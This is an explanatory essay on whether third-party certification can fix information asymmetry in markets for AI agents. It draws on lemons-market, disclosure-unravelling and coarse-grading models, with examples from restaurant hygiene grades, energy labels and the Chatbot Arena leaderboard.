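# Can third-party certification fix information asymmetry in markets for AI agents?

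## What do buyers of AI agents not know, and what can a certificate add?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as calling tools, sending messages or making payments. The seller of an agent usually knows more about its quality than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry. One old remedy is third-party certification, in which an organisation separate from the seller (the certifier) checks a product against a standard and publishes the result. In the United States the practice goes back at least to 1894, when, according to Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. A growing number of firms now offer similar services for AI agents.

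AI agents are hard to judge because a product that accepts almost any request has no single error rate for its seller to report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a machine-learning model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding (the code that instructs the model and connects it to tools). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It includes only products that could work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, change things in their environment and handle vague instructions.

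### What the seller knows

Sellers often list an agent's skills through protocols such as MCP and A2A, which let one program find and call another. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that such a listing states only whether an agent has a skill, with no field for how often the result is correct or the document length beyond which accuracy falls. Errors also compound when agents delegate to one another. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time is right only about 61% of the time.

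The seller at least has its own tests and its experience with other customers, but it may still know little about a particular buyer's work. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of Breeze, its tool for businesses to build their own agents, and that those businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. Where neither side knows the error rate, the problem is shared ignorance, and a test would inform both.

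Buyers find it harder to learn how an agent behaves in rare or hostile situations. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent carries them out as though its user had given them. In 2025, security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser-based agent. Staufer and colleagues could find no agent-specific safety evaluation for Comet. Of the 30 agents they studied, 25 had no published internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information on third-party testing. Some of the companies may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results, but buyers cannot tell which.

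Buyers also may not know which model an agent uses. Most agent sellers rent a model from another company, so they may not know either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can profit by billing for a large model while secretly serving a smaller or compressed one that costs less to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that swapping the model on only a small share of requests still saves the provider money and is hard to detect, because most answers are unaffected.

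Buyers also cannot see how an agent handles data. They see its answer, but not what stayed in its memory afterwards or where else the data went.

The product can also change after the sale. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered model names with a date or other version label, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one in its safety documents. The name deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, while the model behind it has moved through several versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 of them. The test detects any systematic difference, including new hardware, so the count doesn't measure how many changes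 made a model worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites one harmful case, in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests while the customer's connection looked the same as before.

### When a buyer can find out

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Phillip Nelson began this classification in 1970 with search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, and experience goods, which they judge by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Car repair is the standard example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new part.

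An agent has qualities of all these kinds. Buyers can see its price and list of connected tools before purchase. They learn its speed, and whether it books the right flight, by using it. They may never learn whether its summary of a contract left out an obligation unless they redo the work by hand. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), which studies a laboratory market containing bad AI systems, starts from the premise that users often cannot verify quality before or after use. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) says the same of people who consult a language model as an expert.

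*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a paper on the economics of credence goods, distinguishes undertreatment (a cheap fix where the customer needed an expensive one), overtreatment (an expensive fix where the customer needed a cheap one) and overcharging (billing for the expensive fix and supplying the cheap one). Covert model substitution closely matches overcharging, and it becomes undertreatment when the cheaper model can't do the task adequately. In the paper's model, competition can keep experts honest at no cost, but only under several conditions. One is that customers can verify which treatment they got, or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one.

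A certifier could supply some of that verification. It can also detect rare faults that a single customer is unlikely to see. Suppose an agent leaks confidential data once in 10,000 tasks. A buyer who gives it 100 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing a leak, while a tester who runs 30,000 comparable tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester only has to do this once for all buyers.

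### The market for lemons

Hidden quality can damage a market even if buyers pay less to allow for the risk. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic explanation, using second-hand cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon". Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average car on sale gets worse.

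Akerlof gives an extreme example in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse at every price, and no cars are sold even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

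A simpler version with AI agents shows where a certificate could help. Suppose half the agents on sale are good, each worth $100 to a buyer and costing its seller $70 to provide. The other half are bad, each worth $20 and costing $10. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average value, $60. Sellers of good agents would lose $10 per sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers come to see that only bad agents remain, and the price falls to $20. This withdrawal of good sellers is called adverse selection. For every 100 agents originally on sale, trade could have created $2,000 of value ($30 on each good agent and $10 on each bad one), but it now creates $500.

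Now add a certifier who can tell good from bad without error. A certified agent sells for $100, so its seller has $30 left over after costs, and any certificate that costs less than $30 per sale brings the good sellers back. (Real tests make mistakes, which alters the sums.)

Good sellers do not always need a certificate to stay in the market, however. In the example, the average price covers their costs whenever more than 62.5% of agents are good. At 70%, buyers would offer $76 and good sellers would make $6 a sale without a certificate. They would still have reason to buy one for $20, because it would raise their profit to $10 a sale. Once they did, the price of uncertified agents would drop, and good sellers would be spending $20 per agent to make sales they were already making. A small firm with a good agent, for which the certificate came to $40 a sale, could neither afford it nor survive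 at the lower uncertified price. The economists Creane, Jeitschko and Sim give this effect as one reason costly certification can leave a market worse off, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push out some high-quality producers.

It is not obvious which side of such a line the market for agents is on. Mittal argues that open networks of agents are a lemons market, because a reliable provider pays for computing and careful engineering but earns no more than one that merely claims to be reliable. This argument is theoretical and does not draw on market measurements. Demand has not collapsed. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% were at least experimenting with agents. But experimenting costs little, and buyers in a busy market can still pay too little for reliability. This milder form of the problem seems more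 plausible.

### Quality that slips after the sale

Buyers face moral hazard as well as adverse selection, because the sellers who stay in the market are tempted to let quality slip when buyers cannot see it. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models this problem for AI agents. In each period, a seller chooses how much effort to spend checking the underlying model's answers before passing them on. The customer cannot observe this effort, but leaves for good after a hallucination (a false answer, or a false claim to have done something). The fear of losing future business makes checking worthwhile. Without future business, effort falls to zero and sellers compete only on price and the choice of underlying model. Effort rises with the share of customers for whom mistakes are expensive, and the paper therefore predicts more careful checking in law and medicine.

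The model's weak point is its assumption that customers notice every hallucination. Many legal and medical services are credence goods, where a wrong answer can go unnoticed for years. The threat of customers leaving may therefore be weakest in the sectors where the model predicts the most checking.

A certificate that brings good sellers back may do nothing about moral hazard, and can make matters worse. In the example, a seller could earn a certificate with the $70 agent, then switch to the $10 one and keep charging $100, making an extra $60 a sale until somebody noticed. To address this, Mittal proposes that test results expire after a set time, and immediately if the model behind the agent changes.

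Someone then has to detect the change. With the method of Chauvin and colleagues, hourly checks of one model service would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices they used. But the service must return probabilities along with its text, and only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway did so. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers had terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage outside checks.

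Reputation, guarantees and insurance also address these problems. Reputation hurts a seller after a failure because customers do not come back. A guarantee moves the cost of failure from buyer to seller, if the buyer can recognise and prove the failure. Insurance pays for the loss and gives the insurer a reason to investigate quality, but insurers can also know less than their customers, as in Akerlof's example of adverse selection among older people seeking medical insurance.

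### Who does what behind a certificate

Certification involves several jobs. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, a standard setter writes the requirements, for instance that the agent must never pay into a newly changed bank account without a person's approval. A tester runs the agent through many invoices, some with forged emails announcing a change of account, and counts the failures. An auditor collects these results and the seller's records on data handling and updates, and checks them against the standard. The certifier uses that evidence to decide whether to issue the certificate, and later whether to renew or withdraw it. An accreditor approves the certifiers and auditors. One organisation may hold several of these roles. The fire insurers' bureau of 1894, for example, both ran the tests and reported the results.

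Every certificate also has a scope, meaning the exact agent, version, tools and uses it covers. If the seller of the invoice agent connects it to a payroll system, a certificate for invoices doesn't cover the new use. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could cover which tools an agent can reach, how much autonomy it has and how it treats sensitive information. They would exclude claims that nobody knows how to establish, such as a useful bound on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, because such a guarantee could give a false sense of security. They also ask how a buyer can check that a certificate belongs to the agent in use. This is a practical obstacle now, because none of Abraham and Bucknall's nine providers let outsiders match the model in service to its documentation.

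### What would count as a fix

Certification would fix the information problem if buyers could tell good agents from bad ones, good sellers stayed in the market, and sellers had reason to improve. Even a scheme that measures quality perfectly can meet some of these conditions and not others. In the earlier example, where half the agents are good, suppose a seller of bad agents could build good ones instead. The seller earns $10 on a bad agent sold at $20 and would earn $30 minus the price of the certificate on a good, certified one, so improving pays only if the certificate costs less than $20. If it costs $25, buyers can tell the agents apart and the good sellers return, but the seller of bad agents has no reason to improve, because profit per sale would fall from $10 to $5.

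## Why don't good sellers simply prove their quality themselves?

In the lemons example, good sellers left because buyers could not tell their agents from bad ones. A seller with convincing test results could avoid that problem by publishing them, without any certifier. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, every seller except the worst will voluntarily publish their results, which is known as unravelling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces the argument to Viscusi in 1978 and Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, among others.

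Suppose five sellers offer agents worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to a buyer, and each can prove its agent's worth for free. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, $60. The seller of the $100 agent does better by publishing its proof and charging $100. The four silent agents are now worth $50 on average, so the seller of the $80 agent publishes too. The average then falls to $40, so the seller of the $60 agent publishes, and then to $30, so the seller of the $40 agent publishes. Only the seller of the $20 agent has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer from its silence that its agent is worth $20.

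For good sellers to prove their quality themselves, they must know their own quality, proof must be free and trustworthy, and buyers must assume that sellers who offer no proof have low quality. Real markets meet none of these conditions.

### When proof costs money

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and every seller would rather sell than not. Proving quality costs *c* per sale. Let *t* be the quality at which a seller earns the same whether or not it proves its quality. Sellers below *t* stay silent, so buyers pay them the group's average quality, *t*/2. A seller at *t* that proves its quality earns *t* − *c*. Setting *t* − *c* = *t*/2 gives *t* = 2*c*, so sellers with quality below 2*c* stay silent.

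Only sellers with quality above 2*c* therefore disclose. If *c* is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.5 and a quarter of sellers stay silent. A seller of quality 0.4 would keep 0.15 after paying for proof, but gets 0.25 by staying silent. If *c* is more than 1, nobody discloses, because even the best seller would keep less than the market average. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) published the original models with such cutoffs.

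For software, the cost of testing per sale depends heavily on how much the seller sells. A $50,000 test adds 50 cents per sale for a company with 100,000 sales, and $50 for one with 1,000. A small company with a good agent may therefore publish no test results, while a large one with a mediocre agent publishes its results. Buyers who infer low quality from a lack of results will then be wrong about some of the small companies.

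### Sellers with nothing to show

Some sellers cannot prove their quality because they have never measured it. Dye showed in 1985 that bad sellers can hide among them. If quality again ranges from 0 to 2 and proof is free, but a fifth of sellers have no test results, buyers cannot tell these sellers from ones that tested and withheld the result.

The silent group now contains the untested sellers, whose average quality is 1, and the tested sellers below some cutoff *t*. A share *t*/2 of tested sellers falls below the cutoff, with average quality *t*/2, so the price of a silent product is

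(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *t*/2).

A tested seller stays silent if the price paid to silent sellers is higher than its own quality, so the cutoff *t* equals that price, about 0.62. Nearly a third of tested sellers stay silent. A seller that knows its quality is 0.3 gets about twice what its product is worth, at the expense of the untested sellers, who receive 0.62 for products worth 1 on average.

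Municipal bonds may be an example of sellers not proving their quality because they don't know it themselves. Towns are poorly informed about how their bonds compare with others, and Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating. In the agent market, buyers can't tell a start-up that has never run a security test from a company that ran one and withheld a bad result.

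### Buyers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

Unravelling also stops if buyers are too trusting. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then had to act with or without it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be trusting, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback on their decisions.

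Sellers of low-quality products can gain from silence even if only a minority of buyers are too trusting. Suppose a quarter of buyers assume that a silent product is of average quality, 1, while the rest correctly estimate the average quality of the silent group. If the market price is the average of all buyers' estimates, sellers with quality below 0.4 stay silent even though proof is free and every seller has it. If half of buyers make the trusting assumption, the cutoff rises to about 0.67. Feedback would help buyers correct the mistake, but a company that buys one agent every year or two gets little of it and may never learn what the seller left out.

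Field evidence is harder to interpret. US food makers could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 took effect. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared salad dressing sales before and after labels became compulsory. Before the law, all low-fat dressings had labels and most of the fattier ones did not, so voluntary disclosure had worked for low-fat products. But fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest lost significant sales once they had to carry labels.

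That fall in sales shows that sellers of the worst dressings had benefited from leaving them unlabelled, even in a market where labels were cheap and credible. It does not show that shoppers had been naive, because a shopper who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still avoid the worst ones after learning which they were.

### The cleanest restaurants kept quiet

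An experiment in local government came closer to the textbook conditions. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, receive two unannounced hygiene inspections a year. From October 2011, the inspector began by asking the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade from A to D, which the county would post online. If the manager refused, the website would show "not participating". But the county published the full list of violations either way, with the chart for turning them into a grade, so customers could still work out the grade with one more click and a short calculation.

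*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined about 65,000 inspections under this system and found that only 58% led to a posted grade. Restaurants took part 66% of the time when they earned an A, 49% when they earned a B and 30% otherwise. That fits a model in which disclosure carries some burden, perhaps only having to find the manager. Still, 49% of the restaurants that refused would have received an A.

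Oddly, among the A restaurants, the cleaner ones had posted their grades 60% of the time at each restaurant's latest inspection, compared with 67% for the less clean ones. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignalling, an idea from Feltovich, Harbaugh and To. A restaurant that only just earns an A needs to post it to set itself apart from the Bs, while one that is confident of good customer reviews can set itself apart from such restaurants by not posting. *False Modesty* also examines what happens when people take boasting about good news as a bad sign in itself.

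Countersignalling also fits two other findings. A-grade restaurants with better records on Yelp were less likely to post, and the reversal did not appear among B restaurants. But the gap is only seven percentage points, and countersignalling cannot explain why so many B and C restaurants took part or why others refused. Inattention and small inconveniences probably matter more. Some restaurants that posted an A online did not show it to customers at the door. In one neighbourhood, a research assistant found 15 restaurants with an A online, and only seven displayed the card on the premises, though Bederson and colleagues do not treat the neighbourhood as typical of the county.

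### What developers of AI agents publish

Countersignalling doesn't seem to explain silence about AI agents. If it did, the most respected companies would publish least, but Staufer and colleagues found that the large AI companies published most. They looked for public information on eight safety-related topics for each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025, and found none for 135 of the 240 pairings of agent and topic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information on all eight topics, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each.

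Developers also publish more about what their agents can do than about how they fail. Staufer and colleagues found results on capability benchmarks (standard tasks used to compare systems) for nine agents. Only four had a system card, a developer's account of tests and risks, for the agent itself. Cards for the underlying model leave out much of what matters, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex, had documented third-party testing.

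Cost is part of the reason. Large companies can spread the cost of testing over many customers, and companies that build their own models already have staff who run evaluations. Large companies may also publish test results to satisfy governments or protect their reputations. Sellers of business software mostly publish evidence of sound data security, which their customers are used to asking for. HubSpot, for example, lists several compliance certifications for its Breeze agents and names a firm that tested the system by trying to break into it, but gives neither the method nor the results, so buyers have to take the outcome on trust.

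Some sellers may show serious customers more under a confidentiality agreement, which the index would miss because it covers only public documents. That helps a bank with a purchasing department more than it helps a small business. Many of these prominent products sell well with most of their safety record blank, which would not happen if buyers assumed the worst about whatever sellers leave out. Buyers may be too trusting, or they may care less about safety than about what the agent can do.

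### Publishing only the best score

A seller that publishes results can still choose which ones to show. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, though not complete agents. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

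Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private entries from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and complained that its models had been shown to visitors too rarely, but their main test does not depend on anyone's motives.

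Two identical copies of one Cohere model, entered on a model-ranking site without its organisers' knowledge, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

A company that enters many versions of a model in Arena and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, which roughly fits the margins of error Singh and colleagues report, a company that entered 27 identical copies and published the best score would gain about 20 points on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so the company can gain further by picking the version that visitors like best. Each entry also gives the company more of the visitors' questions, and training on them helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of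 Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

A seller can try several certifiers or tests and publish only the best result, a practice called certifier shopping. The unravelling argument relies on buyers being suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing, so it doesn't apply to a seller who has published a real score. To correct for the selection, buyers would need to know how many attempts the seller made. Without that information, a company that entered once and published the result looks worse than an equally good one that entered ten times and published its best score.

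### What a third party adds, and what a law adds

A third party can make proof verifiable by running the test itself, keeping the questions secret and reporting the result in a form the seller cannot edit. But Chatbot Arena was a third party, and its rules allowed selective reporting. Independence helps only if the tester also records every attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish the score of every entry, including private ones, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three. They also point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could buy.

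A certifier could go further and publish the names of sellers that applied and failed. Buyers could then tell a failed seller from one that had never taken the test, so bad sellers could no longer hide among untested ones in the way Dye described. But sellers apply voluntarily, and in Asseyer and Weksler's model, part of what they pay for is the option of hiding a bad result. If a certifier removes that option, fewer sellers may apply, and those with doubts about their product may stay away.

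A legal duty to disclose covers even the sellers with the most to hide, so trusting buyers no longer need to draw conclusions from silence. But buyers still have to notice what sellers disclose. *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior* used the gradual introduction of compulsory warning labels in supermarkets to measure their effect. The labels reduced demand for breakfast cereals, but the results for chocolates and cookies were inconclusive. This suggests that a warning matters when it is unexpected, since most people already know that chocolate is fattening. Similarly, a general notice that AI agents make mistakes would probably change little, while an error rate that differs between products could change which one a company buys.

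If quality ranges from 0 to 2 and disclosure costs 0.25, a law requiring disclosure would also make the lowest quarter of sellers pay 0.25 each to prove the quality of products worth 0.25 on average. That spending is wasted if buyers would have bought the same products anyway. It can be worthwhile if sellers improve their products in response, or if buyers use the information to decide which tasks to hand over and which to check. The case for requiring disclosure is stronger still when a bad agent harms people outside the sale, such as a buyer's customers when it leaks their data, because they had no say in the price.

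If a law only requires sellers to publish the test results they have, a seller with doubts about its agent can avoid publishing a bad result by not testing. Under a voluntary rule, testing can only help the seller, who can hide a bad result. A law meant to inform buyers about agents would therefore have to require testing as well as publication.

### When certificates empty the rest of the market

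Certificates lower the price of uncertified agents, as in the earlier example with 70% good agents, and this can make the whole uncertified market collapse. *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* (Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, 2019) models this for a market that has enough good products to keep good sellers in business before certification.

A version with round numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 100 customers, whose valuations of a good agent range evenly from $0 to $100, and 40 sellers with one agent each. Half the agents are good and cost $30 to supply. The others are worthless and cost nothing. Without certificates, the 40 customers who value a good agent most each buy one. The lowest valuation among them is $60, and each has a 50% chance of getting a good agent, so the price is $30, which just covers a good seller's costs. The 20 good agents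 go to customers who value them at $80 on average, so the market creates $1,000 of value after costs.

A perfect and free certificate would raise the total value created to $1,200, because the good agents would go to the 20 keenest customers. Suppose instead that the test is free and fails every bad agent, but passes only half of the good ones. Ten good agents earn a certificate and go to the ten keenest customers, which leaves 10 good agents and 20 worthless ones uncertified. The keenest remaining customer would pay at most $30 for a one-in-three chance of a good agent, and everyone else would pay less. Good sellers cannot cover their costs, so they withdraw, and the uncertified market collapses. The total value created is $650, compared with $1,000 without any certificate. In this example, the test has to pass about 81% of good agents before the market is better off with it.

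An expensive test can do the same damage even if it makes no mistakes. Sellers of certified agents would charge $80 and keep $50 after supply costs, so good sellers would pay almost $50 for a certificate. But any certificate price above $10 leaves the market worse off than it would be without certificates. Each seller weighs the fee against its own gain and ignores the loss to the group it leaves behind.

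The model makes the strong assumptions that quality is fixed, so certification cannot lead anyone to improve, and that sellers cannot retake a test they fail. The outcome also depends on what a good product costs to supply. If half the products are good and that cost is below $25, the uncertified market can survive some certification, because good sellers can stay in business at a lower price. The uncertified market is therefore more likely to collapse for agents that run for hours on expensive models than for simple ones that cost a few cents per task.

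## Should a certificate report a pass or a detailed score?

Certifiers often test a product in detail but publish little of the results. A third party measures an appliance's energy use before it can carry the American Energy Star label, but the label gives no energy figure and shows only that the appliance met the standard. Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps its exact test results confidential. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to earn AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but the certificate shows only that they passed.

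Coarse disclosure reports quality as pass or fail or in a few broad grades, while detailed disclosure gives exact scores or full test results. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, point out that cost can't explain why certifiers choose coarse disclosure, because a certifier that already has the exact score saves nothing by withholding it. Some certifiers make money by reporting less precise results, but nonprofits ran 209 of the 363 environmental labelling schemes in a 2009 index, and many nonprofit certifiers aim to inform consumers.

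### How a vaguer grade can inform buyers better

Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue that a simple pass can attract sellers whom a detailed score would deter, because certification is usually voluntary and costs the seller something. A seller whose product would barely pass has little reason to pay for a certificate that reveals this, but more reason to pay for one that gives it the same "pass" as better products. With a simple pass, buyers lose detail about the sellers who would have applied anyway, but they learn something about sellers who would otherwise not have applied.

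In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's main example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own quality, and a certificate costs *c*. The certifier measures quality without error and wants to minimize the expected squared error of buyers' estimates, which is the squared gap between true and estimated quality, averaged over all sellers. Without certificates, buyers would guess 0.5 for every seller, and the error would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

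To put this in dollars, suppose agents are worth between $0 and $100 to a customer and the test costs $50,000. A seller with 1,250 customers pays $40 per customer, so *c* is 0.4.

With exact scores, only sellers with quality above 2*c* apply, as explained earlier, so here only agents worth more than $80 get a certificate. Buyers know exactly what those agents are worth and guess $40 for all the others. All the error comes from the uncertified agents and equals 2*c*³/3, or 0.0427.

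If the certifier reports only whether an agent is worth more than $50, buyers value a certified agent at $75 and an uncertified one at $25. The $50 difference exceeds the $40 cost of certification, so every seller who can pass applies. The seller of a $60 agent keeps $35 with certification and $25 without it, whereas under exact scores it would keep $20 with certification and $40 without it. Buyers are never wrong by more than $25 about any agent, and the error is 1/48, or 0.0208, about half the error under exact scores.

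When certification is cheaper, the comparison reverses and exact scores are more informative. If each seller has 2,500 customers, the cost falls to $20 per customer and *c* falls to 0.2. Every seller whose agent is worth more than $40 then applies for an exact score, and the error is 0.0053, compared with 0.0208 still for pass-fail. The two are equally informative when *c* is about 0.315.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider honours grading, in which applicants just above the bar get a plain pass and those above a higher threshold get exact scores. At *c* = 0.4, the certifier would pass agents worth $40 to $80 and publish the exact value of anything better. Buyers would pay $60 for an agent with a pass and $20 for an uncertified one, and the $40 difference would just cover the cost of certification. The error is *c*³/6, which is lower than under either of the other schemes whenever *c* is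 below 0.5.

| What the certifier publishes | Expected squared error | At *c* = 0.2 | At *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 2*c*³/3 | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Pass or fail | 1/48 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Honours grading | *c*³/6 | 0.0013 | 0.0107 |

These figures leave out what sellers spend on certificates. At *c* = 0.4, exact scores attract 20 of every 100 sellers and honours grading attracts 60, so sellers spend three times as much under honours grading. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what buyers do with the information, which the model doesn't cover. The honours cutoffs are also fragile. If some good sellers go uncertified for other reasons, such as never having run a test, buyers will pay more than $20 for an uncertified agent, and the plain pass will no longer be worth $40. The certifier would have to widen the pass band until the pass was worth $40 again.

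### How many grades

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when certification costs sellers something, the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honours grading, never exact scores for everyone who applies. As the cost approaches zero, the pass band shrinks and almost every seller gets an exact score.

Whether a pass or a detailed score is better depends on how common good products are. If bad products are more common, with numbers falling steadily as quality rises, honours grading is best up to a cost of about 0.41, and plain pass-fail is best above that. If good products are more common, with numbers rising steadily, exact scores attract no sellers once the cost exceeds a third, while a pass can still attract them at a cost of almost two thirds. But a pass works at such high costs only if nearly every seller is certified, so that buyers take a missing certificate as a sign of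 the worst quality. The market for AI agents is new and most sellers have no certificate, so buyers have no reason to draw that conclusion.

A certificate with several grades can make sense when buyers already expect more of some sellers than of others. LEED, which certifies the environmental quality of buildings, has four levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that Silver may not be worth the cost for a firm with a good reputation, but can be for a firm with a bad one. A pass-fail standard set for the first firm would exclude the second. The same could be true of a famous AI company and a little-known start-up.

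### What voluntary and compulsory labels look like

If certifiers use coarse grades to attract applicants, schemes that don't need applicants should publish more detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined environmental labels in OECD countries. Only 5 of the 174 voluntary labels for which they found grading data gave exact grades or more than a few levels, compared with all 5 compulsory labels. On American appliances, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Product reviewers such as CNET, which also don't need the maker's consent, publish numerical ratings.

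The evidence is weaker than it looks, because it includes only five compulsory labels. In the 2014 draft of *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen also acknowledge that governments may be more likely to make a label compulsory when quality is easy to measure, which would itself produce finer grades. And a count of labels can't show that any firm applied because the grade was coarse.

There is more direct evidence against a rival explanation, that shoppers can't cope with exact figures. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on EnergyGuide labels with star ratings. The commission reviewed the research, ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact information about energy costs.

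For AI agents, how much detail buyers get depends heavily on whether testers need the seller's permission. Anyone with an account can test many agents and publish exact results. But if restrictive terms like those Abraham and Bucknall found at most model providers keep independent testers away, buyers will have to rely on certificates that sellers choose to buy, which are the most likely to lack detail.

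### When sellers choose the test

Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers know their own quality and that the certifier wants to inform buyers. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, assume that the seller at first knows no more than buyers do and chooses its own test. A test may produce no usable result, so a seller with a bad result can hide it by claiming to have none. Buyers see which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result.

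Under these conditions, sellers end up choosing the test that, if buyers knew about it, would lead to the lowest price for a product without a published result. Suppose buyers believe that sellers use test A, and pay $40 for a product without a published result. Test B is better at exposing bad products, so buyers would pay only $30 for such a product if they knew that sellers used B. A seller who secretly switches to B can publish a good result, or withhold a bad one and still get $40 because buyers think it used A. Sellers therefore earn more by switching, so buyers cannot keep believing that they use A.

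This pushes sellers towards more accurate tests, which is good for buyers. But a seller only cares about separating itself from sellers that publish no result. Adding detail to the results it would publish anyway raises its price after some results and lowers it after others, leaving the average price unchanged. If a pass-fail test is slightly cheaper, or more likely to produce a result in time, sellers will prefer it.

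Sellers also prefer a bar that is too low. Take the earlier example in which quality ranges from 0 to 2, testing is free and a fifth of sellers have no result. When tests gave exact scores, sellers hid those below 0.62, and buyers paid 0.62 for a product with no disclosed score. If sellers switch to a pass-fail test, they will set the bar at the same 0.62, and 69% of tested products will pass. Sellers will earn the same on average, but buyers will be worse off because the expected squared error in their estimates of quality will rise from 0.127 to 0.215. On this wider scale, the error would be 0.333 with no information.

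The low bar passes some products that are closer in quality to the silent group than to the other products that pass. Certified products sell for 1.31, the average quality of those that pass. A product of quality 0.7 is much closer to 0.62 than to 1.31, so buyers would value it more accurately if it failed. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a planner who wanted prices to reflect quality would set the bar halfway between the two prices. In this example, the bar would be 1.13, only 43% of tested products would pass, and the error would fall to 0.163. That is still worse than exact scores, and they note that having more grades is generally better in their model.

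The two papers therefore disagree about whether a simple pass is good for buyers, and the answer depends on whether exact scores would deter many middling sellers from taking the test. If they would, a pass can inform buyers better; otherwise it only discards information. Sellers of AI agents probably fall between the two cases, since they know something about their own product but can still be surprised by a thorough test. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers who already have good news may choose a harder test to stand out, so not every seller will choose the easiest one. For the rest, someone else has to require a harder test, such as a regulator, an insurer or a group of large customers.

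### Buyers who need different things

Both models treat quality as a single number that every buyer values the same way. Real buyers have different requirements, so a pass at somebody else's threshold may be of little use to them.

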